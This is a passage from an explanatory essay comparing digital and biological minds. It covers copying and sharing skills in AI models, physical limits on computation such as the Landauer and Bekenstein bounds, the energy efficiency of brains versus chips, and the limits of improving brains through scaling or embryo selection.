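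Skills may also need less storage than facts. In Li's example, an institution's founding year takes about nine bits to store if there are about 500 plausible years, and reasoning cannot shorten it. He found no sign that newer models fit more facts into the same number of weights, but reasoning and following instructions do compress. Li cites an estimate that the capability developers get from each weight doubles about every three and a half months, so that a 7-billion-weight model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-weight model from 2023 on some general tests. The number of weights therefore roughly indicates how many facts a model can hold, but it is a poor guide to how much data someone would have to transmit to pass on a skill.

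### Speed, memory and editable design

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) gives a longer list of advantages, most of which an uploaded person would share. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives a similar list. Speed is the simplest advantage. A mind that runs 10 per cent faster than an equally skilled rival gains more than a month of extra thinking a year.

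Much of the growth in computing power has come from using more processors side by side, which doesn't always make a digital mind faster. By Amdahl's law, if a fraction f of a job can run in parallel, n processors speed it up by a factor of 1/((1 − f) + f/n). When f is 90 per cent, a thousand processors finish the job only about ten times as fast as one. But they could tackle a larger version of the problem instead. Sotala suggested that extra parallel power and memory might work like a bigger working memory, letting a digital mind follow more trains of thought at once and weigh more considerations in each decision. People think deliberately about one thing at a time, so this could be a larger advantage than speed.

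Copying also changes the supply of skilled workers. A person takes two or three decades to become productive, and Sotala cited a cost of more than $200,000 to raise an American child to 18. A second copy of a trained digital mind costs only the hardware to run it. If developers build copies that lack self-interest, the copies could also work for a common goal without free riders. But Sotala warned that copies of an uploaded person might cooperate no better than people do now.

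The last group of advantages comes from being able to edit the design. Developers can make thousands of copies of a digital mind, make a different change to each, test them all and delete the failures. They can also replace a slow algorithm with a better one. Sotala cited a benchmark for production planning on which computers became 43 million times faster between 1988 and 2003. Hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms for about 43,000. More speculatively, he discussed adding new senses, such as one for perceiving the structure of computer code as directly as people perceive colour.

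Sotala cautioned that many of these advantages depend on how easily someone can understand and modify the mind. Today's neural networks meet this condition only in part, because an engineer can change any weight but usually can't tell what it does. Adapters come closest to the skill modules that Sotala imagined minds sharing, since people publish them online and load them when needed. However, an adapter works only with the model it was trained for. The software around a model is much easier to change, and AI systems already make some of these changes. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, a coding agent added their weight-copying software to another training system in under 30 minutes.

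### Data, updating and shared mistakes

Children learn language from far less material than machines do. They hear between 10⁷ and 10⁸ words in early development, while developers often train models on 10¹² to 10¹³, according to *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026). *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) compares the roughly 15 trillion tokens used to train Meta's Llama 3 with the 100 million or so words a child may have encountered by age 13, a ratio of about 150,000 tokens to one word.

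Researchers have been trying to narrow this difference since 2023 through the BabyLM Challenge, in which entrants train models on fewer than 10 million or 100 million words. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a fourth round that adds Dutch and Chinese to English. But *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) notes that models still typically train on trillions of words.

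Feng and colleagues trained small models on what children hear, using transcripts of home videos from 20 English-speaking families. In one test, the models had to pick the grammatical sentence from a pair, so guessing would score 50 per cent. A model with 124 million weights averaged 55 per cent when trained on a single family's transcripts and scored 67 per cent when trained on all 20 families' transcripts. On a test of everyday knowledge about the world, both versions scored about 50 per cent.

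This was a harsh test for the models because they had only the transcripts, which totaled 2.8 million tokens, much less than one child hears. Children also see and touch the things people talk about, and they start with brains that evolution has shaped for learning. Comparing word counts therefore exaggerates how much more efficient children are, but the exaggeration probably doesn't account for a factor of 100,000.

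Inefficient learning matters less when developers can copy the result. Listening to 10¹³ words at 160 words a minute would take one person about 120,000 years. Thousands of machines can process the text in parallel, and developers need to train the model only once, however many copies they run. People keep more of an advantage where little data exists and collecting more is slow, as with a new disease or an unfamiliar machine.

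Continuous learning is another difficulty. OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), a Korean opinion piece, objects that Hinton makes it sound as if copies learn from their users and update one another in real time. It explains that chatbots mostly learn before release. They seem to learn during a conversation because the software feeds the earlier text back in, but the model's weights stay the same.

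Li's experience with a university hacking contest is an example. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o could identify the contest but gave false names for its challenges. In February 2025, well over a year after the 2023 contest, a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, correctly listed 19 of that year's challenges. Updating a finished model also has a drawback, since Li cites evidence that models lose some facts in later stages of training. A person can learn a new colleague's name over lunch and still know it the next day.

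The objection counts against Hinton's claim that copies share what they learn "instantly", but not against the claim that they can pool it. In reinforcement learning, copies already send back their experience and receive new weights many times during training. OhmyNews also doubts that copies do exactly the same thing, because different hardware and software round numbers differently. Their calculations do differ in this way, but their stored weights can still be identical, and training tolerates small errors. Another objection in the article is that one copy may need to raise a weight that another needs to lower. Averaging settles such conflicts by compromise, so each copy loses some of what it learned.

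Identical copies also make identical mistakes. Suppose five advisers each give a wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. If all five are copies that fail on the same questions, the majority will still be wrong 10 per cent of the time. Li found that related language models share errors. When asked about rare facts, they gave the same wrong answers often enough that he could distinguish models that share weights from models retrained from scratch, without seeing the weights.

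A thousand copies of a model may all miss the same flaw in a bridge design or fall for the same trick. People also share mistakes, through common textbooks and biases, but a thousand people who studied separately will usually disagree about something. Developers can correct every copy at once if somebody notices the error. They can also have a separately trained model check the work, but the two models could not pool what they learn by averaging their weights.

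## What limits does physics set for any information processor?

Brains and computers both have to hold information in something physical. *Quantum Limitations on the Storage and Transmission of Information* starts from the premise that all information belongs to matter, radiation or fields. The laws that govern these carriers limit how fast any processor, living or not, can run, how much it can store and how little energy it can use. These limits lie many powers of ten beyond what brains and chips do now, so they don't prevent machines from getting far ahead of brains.

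### Erasing a bit produces heat

A computer that resets a memory cell to 0 loses the record of what the cell held before. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains why this has a cost. The laws of motion never turn two different starting states into the same final state, so the lost bit has to go somewhere. If no other part of the computer keeps it, it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer (not the psychologist who measured human memory) worked out the minimum in 1961:

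heat per erased bit ≥ kT ln 2

Here T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the minimum is 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so the most it could erase is:

20 J/s ÷ (2.97 × 10⁻²¹ J) = 6.7 × 10²¹ bits per second

The Landauer limit applies to erasing information, and a computer can do a great deal without erasing any. Flipping a bit loses no information, because flipping it again restores it. An AND gate does lose information. It outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. But a gate can compute AND reversibly if it passes both inputs through unchanged and writes the answer on a third line. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done reversibly, and according to Sandberg the extra time and memory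 are modest.

Some erasure is unavoidable in practice. Correcting an error erases information because it turns several possible wrong states into one right state. A computer that records observations of an unpredictable world also fills its memory and eventually has to erase some of them.

Practical switches need much more energy than kT ln 2. The chance that heat knocks a bit over an energy barrier of height E is roughly proportional to e^(−E/kT), and for a barrier of only kT ln 2 that factor is one half, which is far too large for a reliable switch. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) puts the minimum for logic that must not make mistakes at about 100 kT per switching operation. At that energy, 20 watts would power about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. Neural networks tolerate occasional errors, so hardware for running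 them could use less energy per operation.

### Speed, storage and distance

A system also needs energy to change quickly. In quantum mechanics every energy level has its own frequency, and a system reaches a new, clearly distinguishable state when its components drift far enough out of step. With little energy, they drift apart slowly. Margolus and Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* that reaching such a state takes at least h/4E, where h is Planck's constant and E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level. A system can therefore alternate between two states at a rate of up to 4E/h. A long computation has to pass through many different states, which halves the maximum rate to 2E/h. Each extra joule therefore allows at most 3 × 10³³ more steps a second.

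An older bound used the spread of a system's energy instead of its average. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, combined the two bounds, so that whichever gives the longer minimum time applies.

Lloyd used the faster rate, 4E/h, to calculate how fast one kilogram of matter in a volume of one litre could compute. If all its mass were available as energy, it would have 9 × 10¹⁶ joules and could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Dividing the energy among more processors doesn't change the total, because each one runs proportionately slower. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues for bounds a thousand times tighter for parallel computing and a billion times tighter for serial computing, which would still allow an enormous number of operations.

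The best-known limit on storage is the Bekenstein bound. A sphere of radius R containing energy E can hold at most

I ≤ 2πER/(ħc ln 2) bits

where ħ is h/2π and c is the speed of light. For a kilogram in a litre this comes to about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Lloyd got a much lower figure, 2 × 10³¹ bits, by counting the states available to a litre of radiation with the same energy, so the Bekenstein bound is a very loose ceiling for an object like this.

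The meaning of the Bekenstein bound is also less settled than its formula suggests. Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, point out that the widely accepted proof, by the physicist Horacio Casini, concerns how well someone confined to a region can tell a state from empty space. They tested the bound on a model of communication in which the receiver has access to only part of space. Ordinary bits and quantum bits obeyed it, but a weaker quantum resource called a zero-bit did so only when the sender's space and energy were also limited. This exception offers no obvious way to store more data in practice.

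The last limit is distance, because no signal travels faster than light. Crossing a computer of radius R takes at least 2R/c, or a third of a nanosecond for a machine 10 centimetres wide. The amount of information a signal can carry is much less of a constraint. By Sandberg's figures, a one-watt transmitter one metre square could send up to 1.6 × 10²¹ bits a second to a receiver of the same size a metre away, about four billion times the capacity of a 400-gigabit link.

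Lloyd's one-kilogram computer is not a practical design. Its memory would be at nearly 600 million kelvin, and he compares it to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one operation in ten billion produced an error, removing the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the output of the Sun.

His figure for ordinary matter is a better guide to what engineers might approach. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each nucleus stored a bit and changed 10¹⁵ times a second, about as fast as chemical bonds allow, the kilogram would perform 10⁴⁰ operations a second. Heat is still the obstacle, because if each operation erased one bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, well over 100 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Engineers would have to avoid erasing bits or find some extraordinary way to cool the computer long before it reached the quantum speed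 limit.

### Computers the size of planets

More matter means more processing, but size makes delay and cooling worse. Sandberg measured delay by the ratio

S = length ÷ (signal speed × cycle time)

S is the time a signal takes to cross a processor divided by the processor's cycle time. When S is about 1 or less, a signal can get from any part to any other within roughly one cycle. The brain is about 0.1 metres long, its signals travel at around 100 metres a second and its neurons have a cycle of about a millisecond, so its S is about 1. The mind as a whole works more slowly, over hundreds of milliseconds. Sandberg calculated that a humanlike mind running at normal speed, with signals travelling at the speed of light, could spread over 30,000 kilometres before delay began to slow it. If it ran a million times faster, it would have to fit within 30 metres.

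So a planet-sized computer can't be one very fast mind. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* calculates that a machine with a radius of 6,000 kilometres could synchronise all its parts only 25 times a second. Designers could get around this by dividing the machine into small parts that run fast internally and exchange results more slowly, and grouping these into larger, slower units. Brains do something similar, with quick low-level systems handling most perception and movement and slower ones stepping in when needed. But the parts of the planet-sized machine would wait a very long time, relative to their internal speed, for each other's results, and the machine might be more like a society than a person.

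Sandberg sketched such a machine and called it Zeus. It is a diamond-like ball with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and nearly twice the mass of the Earth. Its processors are each about 0.3 millimetres across and switch every trillionth of a second. They form a layer only 1,350 metres deep at the surface, because long-distance wiring fills almost everything below. Zeus could store up to 10⁴⁷ bits and perform perhaps 10⁴⁹ operations a second. Sandberg wanted to keep it at 4 kelvin, where it could radiate away only 10¹⁰ watts, enough for 2.6 × 10³² erasures a second. Zeus could therefore erase only about one bit in every 40 million billion operations, so it would need reversible computing that works almost perfectly.

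The cooling problem comes from geometry. A ball produces heat throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface. If it gives off P watts per cubic metre and cools by radiating into empty space, its largest possible radius is

R = 3σT⁴/P

where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin⁴ and T is the highest temperature it can stand. A brain gives off about 14,300 watts per cubic metre. At 3,600 kelvin, near the melting point of the toughest materials, a ball of stuff that generated heat as densely as a brain could have a radius of two kilometres. At body temperature, the limit is 11 centimetres. Pumped coolant allows larger sizes, as blood does for a whale, but the pipes take up room and lengthen the wiring.

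In many reversible designs, each operation wastes less energy when the machine runs more slowly, so a slower computer can be much larger without overheating. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* considers a type of logic that limits a passively cooled computer to a radius of 470 metres at full speed. Slowing it to 3 per cent of full speed cuts the heat a thousandfold, which allows a radius of 470 kilometres. The larger machine has a billion times the volume, so it does about 30 million times as many operations in total, even though each part runs more slowly.

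*On the performance and programming of reversible molecular computers* (2021) gives a more general rule. Once heat becomes the constraint, a reversible machine's computing rate grows with its volume to the power 5/6. A thousand times the volume therefore yields about 300 times the rate, compared with only 100 times for an ordinary machine whose rate depends on its surface area. At cosmic sizes, gravity slows the growth further.

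A computer that has to erase many bits must be spread out instead. Sandberg's second design, Uranos, is a swarm of solar-powered machines around a star like the Sun, at the distance of the Earth's orbit. With 3 × 10²⁵ watts of power, it could erase 8 × 10⁴⁵ bits a second, about 30 trillion times as many as Zeus. Messages between its parts would take 11 minutes on average. Sandberg also imagined a 100-kilometre ball of quark matter with the mass of 250,000 suns. This design is much less plausible, because an ordinary mass of that size becomes a black hole if it is squeezed within about 740,000 kilometres, and he had to rely on rapid rotation to keep it from collapsing.

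### Keeping information for centuries

Storing information takes much less energy than processing it, because keeping a bit unchanged takes none in principle. Storage can also be extremely compact, and DNA uses only about 32 atoms per bit. Sandberg reports a design by the engineer Eric Drexler that would mark each bit with a hydrogen or fluorine atom on a carbon chain. Including the equipment to read the data, the design needs about 10 atoms per bit and could hold around 5 × 10²¹ bits per cubic centimetre. At that density, the 5 × 10¹⁴ bits in Zheng and Meister's generous estimate of the brain's capacity would fit in a speck a twentieth of a millimetre wide.

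Reading the information out takes longer. Lloyd considered a memory of 10²³ bits with a connection that carries 10¹² bits a second. Reading all of it would take more than 3,000 years. An archive this dense is useful only with a good index or many readers working in parallel.

Heat slowly scrambles any record, and cooling greatly slows the damage. The rate of damage is proportional to e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy barrier protecting the record, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. For a barrier of 10⁻¹⁹ joules, a typical size for molecules, this factor is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ at room temperature and about 10⁻²¹ at half that temperature. Cosmic rays do damage at any temperature, so a cold archive still needs shielding and some way to repair errors.

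The simplest way to correct errors is to keep three copies of each bit and use the majority value. Suppose each copy has one chance in 1,000 of flipping in a century. After one century, the chance that at least two of the three are wrong is about three in a million. If nobody checks the archive for ten centuries, errors accumulate and the chance rises to about 300 in a million. If someone compares the copies every century and corrects any that disagree with the majority, the total risk over the thousand years is only about 30 in a million. Better codes give the same protection with less duplication. The minimum heat released by correcting a thousandth of those 5 × 10¹⁴ bits at room temperature is tiny, about a billionth of a joule.

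Regular recopying therefore matters more than finding an indestructible medium. Living things have preserved genes by recopying them for far longer than any single molecule of DNA lasts. People and data centres can both keep archives in synthetic DNA, and both need equipment to write and read it, so DNA gives humans no advantage over machines.

### How near is the brain to these limits?

To compare the brain with a ceiling on operations, we must estimate how many operations it performs, but there is no agreed way to count them. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, instead asked how fast a computer would have to be to do the brain's tasks equally well, given the right software. He measured speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers.

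Estimates of the computing power needed to match the brain depend heavily on how much detail of each neuron matters. With 10¹¹ neurons, a simple model that needs 13 operations per millisecond for each neuron gives about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A standard model that tracks the electric currents through a neuron's membrane needs about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Researchers have trained an artificial network to imitate one detailed simulated neuron, and running a copy for every neuron in the brain would take 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith also scaled up from the retina and the visual cortex, whose functions artificial systems can partly reproduce, and used the Landauer limit to set an upper bound for the whole brain.

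He found 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible and thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough. He put the chance that the task needs more than 10²¹ at less than 10 per cent. These are judgements by a philosopher who consulted more than 30 experts, and he warned that neuroscientists have no consensus. The estimates also don't measure what the brain itself does, since a computer might reach the same results by a different method.

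By any of the more plausible estimates, the brain uses far more power than the Landauer limit requires. If it does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second and each erases 1,000 bits, it must give off at least three milliwatts of heat, but it uses 20 watts.

Measurements of single cells support the same conclusion. Cells power their work with ATP molecules, each of which releases roughly 8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. In the blowfly's retina, sending one bit across a chemical synapse uses about 10,000 ATP molecules, a few hundred thousand times the Landauer minimum. Sending a bit as a graded voltage in a larger cell, or as electrical spikes, uses between one million and ten million. Much of this energy goes into overcoming noise, and a weak, slow pathway uses less energy per bit than a strong, fast one. Spreading information over many slow channels, as brains do, therefore saves energy.

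Cells also use energy to stay ready to signal. Niven, Anderson and Laughlin (2007) recorded from light-sensing cells in four species of fly for *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding*. Maintaining a cell's resting voltage in the dark took about 20 per cent of its maximum energy use. A cell therefore uses more energy per bit when it transmits little information.

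These energies are not especially low by the standards of electronics. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) lists 600 femtojoules (6 × 10⁻¹³ joules) for moving a bit across a chip. The blowfly's spikes use between about 80 and 800 femtojoules per bit. Fetching a bit from a separate memory chip takes far more, around 5,000 femtojoules. Brains largely avoid this energy use because a synapse both stores and applies a connection's strength.

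### Does low power give biology a lasting advantage?

The 2026 estimates in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* support a version of the common claim that the brain is vastly more efficient than any computer, with 10¹² to 10¹³ operations per joule for current AI hardware and 5 × 10¹³ to 5 × 10¹⁵ for the brain. *More than MACs* (2025) found a much smaller difference by counting only signals that arrive at synapses, multiplying neurons' average firing rate by their number of synapses and dividing by the energy they use. In a survey of 170 AI accelerators, most fell below the paper's lower figure for the brain, but some that work with 4-bit or 8-bit numbers reached or passed that figure.

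| Processor | Operations per joule | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 chip, 16-bit | 1.4 × 10¹² | Ho and colleagues |
| AI hardware in 2026 | 10¹²–10¹³ | *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* |
| Brain, synaptic signals only | 3.5 × 10¹²–3.5 × 10¹³ | *More than MACs* |
| Brain, 10¹³–10¹⁷ FLOP/s on 20 watts | 5 × 10¹¹–5 × 10¹⁵ | calculated from Carlsmith |
| Best possible ordinary chip, 16-bit | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | Ho and colleagues |
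| Best possible ordinary chip, 4-bit | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | Ho and colleagues |
| Landauer limit at 300 kelvin (bit erasures) | 3.5 × 10²⁰ | *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* |

The rows measure different things, so only large differences mean much. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) argues that such comparisons need explicit rules about what the system includes and which energy uses count. For example, the brain's 20 watts exclude the energy the body uses to supply it, and a chip's power rating excludes the energy the building uses to cool it. Given Carlsmith's range, today's hardware could be anywhere from 20 times more efficient than a brain to 5,000 times less efficient.

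Even a real advantage in power use may not be worth much money. An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, Carlsmith's middle figure for the brain, and uses 700 watts, about 680 more than the brain. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the American industrial price that Ho and colleagues used, the extra power costs about seven cents an hour. They calculated that five years of electricity for the chip would cost $3,000, against $30,000 for the chip itself. Large models need many chips, but the extra power for a hundred of them would cost about $7 an hour. Low power use would become more valuable if energy were scarce, or if chips became so cheap that electricity was the main expense.

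By then the chips would probably be better. Electronic computers in the 1940s used about 100 joules per operation, while modern accelerators use about a trillionth of a joule, according to *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ho and colleagues estimated how much more energy-efficient ordinary digital chips could become. They started with a circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers, which needs about 300 transistors. About a tenth of these switch in a typical step, but control circuits add overhead, so the researchers allowed for 30 to 3,000 switches per operation. Each switch also has to charge a wire. They then ran many random trials combining optimistic and pessimistic values for the energy used by switches and wires.

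Their central estimate is that chips could become about 200 times as energy-efficient as the H100, give or take a factor of five. Efficiency has been doubling roughly every 2.7 years, and at that rate chips would reach this limit in about 21 years. Wires are the hard part to improve, because the charge a given length needs has hardly fallen since 2007. A chip at the limit could perform 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second on 3.4 watts, well below what a brain uses. If matching the brain takes 10¹⁷ operations a second, the same technology would need 340 watts, and the brain would remain more efficient than ordinary chips.

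It might still lose that lead to other hardware, since Ho and colleagues left out analogue and reversible designs. In an analogue circuit, a stored charge can represent a weight, and currents add when they meet in a wire. *Predictive first-principles simulations* discusses a cell that multiplies with two transistors and a capacitor, where a digital circuit needs hundreds of transistors, and predicts that the largest savings will come from this kind of simplification. The drawback is that what a network learns on one analogue device may not work on another, which Hinton calls mortal computation. Engineers who imitate the brain's efficiency too closely could therefore lose the ability to copy a trained network exactly.

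Reversible chips would keep the digital precision. They charge and discharge their circuits gradually to recover most of the energy, but they run more slowly and would require redesigning nearly everything. Ho and colleagues describe this as very challenging in present chip technology. It is still compatible with the Landauer limit, which applies equally to neurons.

Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter could perform 10⁴⁰ operations a second. An H100 and Carlsmith's middle estimate for a brain are both at about 10¹⁵, lower by a factor of about 10²⁵. The same physical limits apply to people and machines, so whether enhanced humans can keep pace depends on which designs can get closer to those limits. Engineers can change a computer's materials, run it near absolute zero or spread it over a whole building, but a living brain has to stay warm, wet and small enough for a person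 to carry.

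## How far could a biological brain be improved?

The laws of physics would let an object the size of a brain compute far more than a brain does, but living tissue is much more restrictive. Neurons send signals along thin fibres at a few metres per second, and the fibres, cells and blood vessels must share limited space. According to two anatomical models, the human brain already has at least about two-thirds of the capacity its design allows. Estimates of what better genes could do range from about three IQ points to an IQ above 1,000. The anatomical models are based on connections and delays, while IQ ranks people against one another, so a brain could improve greatly on one measure and hardly at all on the other.

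### Wires take up room

An axon is the fibre that carries a neuron's signals to other cells. Thicker axons carry signals faster, and the gain is larger if the axon is wrapped in myelin, a fatty insulator. Signal speed rises with the square root of the diameter in a bare axon and in direct proportion to the diameter in an insulated one (Desai-Chowdhry, Brummer and Savage, 2022, *How axon and dendrite branching are guided by time, energy, and spatial constraints*). Doubling the diameter therefore makes signals travel about 1.4 times as fast in a bare axon and twice as fast in an insulated one, but either axon then takes up four times as much space.

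Cochrane and colleagues estimated that myelin increases signal speed tenfold in an axon of the same thickness. Squid have no myelin, and some of their axons need to be a millimetre thick to carry signals at 20 metres a second. Myelinated fibres in the human brain reach about 10 metres a second with a diameter of a few thousandths of a millimetre. But adding myelin was a one-time gain, and any further increase in speed requires thicker fibres.

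If every axon in the brain doubled in diameter, signals would travel twice as fast, but the brain would have about four times the volume and be 1.6 times as wide (the cube root of four). Signals would therefore cross it in about 80 per cent of the present time, which Cochrane and colleagues counted as a 25 per cent improvement. They estimated that the extra blood vessels would reduce the improvement to 15 per cent, and that a brain eight times the present volume would perform 12 per cent worse than today's.

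Even 25 per cent may be too generous. A wider brain needs longer axons, which take up still more space and make the brain wider again. Wen and Chklovskii (2005), in *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter*, allowed for this. In the simplest version of their model, each of N neurons sends one long insulated axon of diameter D to another part of the brain. The brain's width is then roughly D√N. Signals travel at a speed of B × D, where B is a constant that depends on how well insulated axons conduct. The time to cross the brain is:

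D√N ÷ (B × D) = √N ÷ B

Thicker axons don't shorten the delay, because the diameter cancels out. For the 10¹⁰ neurons in the human cortex, the estimated delay is about 20 milliseconds, accurate only to within a factor of ten. Engineers could shorten it only by using fewer neurons or a better insulator than myelin.

An enlarged brain would become too slow, and much too heavy to carry, long before it overheated. Blood supply would also allow a much larger brain. Cochrane and colleagues calculated that blood fills about a fourteenth of the brain, and that this share doubles whenever the brain's radius doubles. After three doublings, blood vessels would take up about half the space, but there would still be room for 250 times as much working tissue as people have now. Their calculation assumed that the brain gives off 50 watts, more than twice the usual figure, so the real limit is probably looser.

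### Would a bigger brain be a better one?

Cochrane and colleagues also asked how many connections each element of the brain should have. With only a few, the brain can be very small, but a signal has to cross many synapses to reach its destination. More connections reduce the number of crossings, but a great many would need so much wiring that the brain would be enormous. The researchers compared three designs, assuming that a signal travels at 10 metres a second and takes about two milliseconds to cross a synapse.

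| Connections per element | Steps to reach any other element | Width of brain | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 1.25 cm | about 100 ms |
| 10,000 (human brain) | 4 | 10 cm | about 20 ms |
| 10¹⁵ (everything connected) | 1 | 100 m | about 10 s |

The human design does best because signals spend about as much time at synapses as in transit. When Cochrane and colleagues varied the connections and the signal speed together, they found a broad plateau. The human brain was 20 to 30 per cent below the top, and the best brain was about twice the present size. In their conclusion, they put the remaining room for improvement at only 10 to 20 per cent. They argued that genetic engineering could not produce a tenfold improvement, because it would have to improve signal speed, synapse speed, the length of the electrical pulse and the supply of energy all at once. Drugs might help people reach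 the limit but wouldn't raise it.

These percentages depend heavily on the paper's narrow definition of intelligence, which includes only the speed of input and of consulting memory. By this definition, two people whose brains have the same size and speed are equally intelligent, even if one is the mathematician John von Neumann. The paper also repeats the myth that people use less than 10 per cent of their mental capacity, which is hard to reconcile with the brain being nearly optimal.

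Another weakness of the calculation for thicker axons is that they add no memory. A brain could instead grow by adding neurons and synapses. By Wen and Chklovskii's formula, signals would take about 1.4 (√2) times as long to cross a brain with twice as many neurons. Accessing twice the memory in 1.4 times the time is a gain of about 40 per cent under Cochrane's definition, which is more than Cochrane and colleagues allowed but far short of tenfold.

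The neuroscientist Michel Hofman reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Evolution of the human brain* (2014). He measured how the parts of the brain scale with its overall size, from small monkeys to humans. Grey matter, which contains the neurons' cell bodies and local connections, increases almost in proportion to the whole brain. White matter, which contains the long insulated axons, increases faster, roughly as brain volume to the power 1.24. It makes up 9 per cent of a pygmy marmoset's brain and about 35 per cent of a human's. In a primate with a brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres, about twice the human size, white matter would make up half.

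Hofman then subtracted the predicted volume of the cortex and its white matter from total brain volume, which leaves the space for everything else, including the cerebellum and brain stem. This space peaks at 366 cubic centimetres in a brain of about 3,500 cubic centimetres. It shrinks in bigger brains and disappears at 8,750 cubic centimetres. Hofman took the peak as the point of maximum processing capacity and placed modern humans at about two-thirds of that maximum.

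This measures capacity only indirectly, because Hofman's model tracks the space left for the rest of the brain, not how well the brain works. The peak is also very sensitive to error. If the cortex of such a large brain were 11 per cent bigger than the trend predicts, no space would remain. Humans have the largest brains of any primate, so no animal can confirm the trend at two and a half times our brain size. Hofman also cites a separate argument that gives a fairly similar figure. Axons from a fold of the cortex have to leave through its base, which narrows as a growing brain folds more tightly. The total area of these openings peaks at a brain volume of about 2,800 cubic centimetres.

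Both models assume that the brain keeps its present design, but birds show that neurons can be packed more tightly. Parrots and songbirds have about twice as many neurons as monkeys with brains of the same weight. A human brain packed this tightly would fit about twice as many neurons in an ordinary skull, so a limit on volume would matter less. It would not be faster, because thinner axons would slow signals by as much as the shorter distances helped. A macaw's brain weighs only about 20 grams, so signals can cross it quickly even in thin axons. Nobody knows whether such tight packing would work in a human brain, which is about 70 times heavier.

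Changes to the wiring could matter more than changes to the cells. Wen and Chklovskii calculated that a network of about 10,000 neurons can give every neuron the chance to connect with every other while keeping delays to around a millisecond. If the whole human cortex were wired this way, signals would take several seconds to cross it. Its actual wiring, with dense local connections and sparse long ones, cuts that to about 20 milliseconds. Evolution has already produced this improvement, but the comparison shows that a wiring plan can cut delays by a factor of 100 or more. Hofman accepts that a brain might develop new structures or more specialised areas. A new plan might even allow more than one deliberate train of thought, a possibility that neither model covers. Nobody has yet proposed a specific design that would do this in living tissue.

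### Choosing among embryos

People with brains of similar size differ widely in ability, partly for genetic reasons. Thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, nearly all with tiny effects. Researchers look for them by comparing the genomes of hundreds of thousands of people with their test results or years of schooling. A polygenic score adds up the variants a person carries, giving more weight to those with a stronger association. A couple having in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can have a clinic calculate each embryo's score and then choose the embryo that scores highest.

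The expected gain depends on how accurate the score is and how many embryos there are. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points. If a score captures a share v of the variance in IQ, the IQs it predicts have a standard deviation of 15√v across the population. Embryos from one couple differ less than unrelated people do, because they all draw on the same two parents' genes. About half of the genetic variance is between families and half is within them, so the standard deviation among one couple's embryos is 15√(v/2). The average gain from choosing the top embryo over a random one is therefore:

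gain = 15 × √(v/2) × Eₙ

Here Eₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It is about 1.16 for five draws, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. With ten embryos and a score that captures half the variance, the gain is 15 × 0.5 × 1.54, or about 11.5 points. If the score captures only a tenth of the variance, the gain is about 5 points. Each extra embryo adds less than the one before, so 1,000 embryos give only about twice the gain of ten.

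*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) used the optimistic figure, a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among a couple's embryos, which assumes a score that captures all the heritable variation. In a simulation of ten million couples, choosing one embryo in ten raised IQ by an average of 11.5 points, enough to take an average child past 78 per cent of the population. Shulman and Bostrom still thought embryo selection alone would probably not have drastic effects over the following 50 years.

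Scores at the time were far less accurate than that. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, used a score that captured 4.3 per cent of the variance in cognitive ability among 919 young Greek men. They paired genomes at random, simulated embryos for each pair and selected the highest-scoring embryo from each batch. The average gain was about 2.5 IQ points with five embryos, a typical number from one round of IVF, and about 3 points with ten.

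A particular family could also gain much less than the average. Karavani and colleagues considered a better score that captures 15 per cent of the variance in IQ. If average parents chose among ten embryos, the selected child would have an expected IQ of 106, but still about a one in four chance of an IQ below 100. The researchers also tested height, which scores predict much better than IQ, in 28 large families with grown children. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families and was shorter than the family's average in five.

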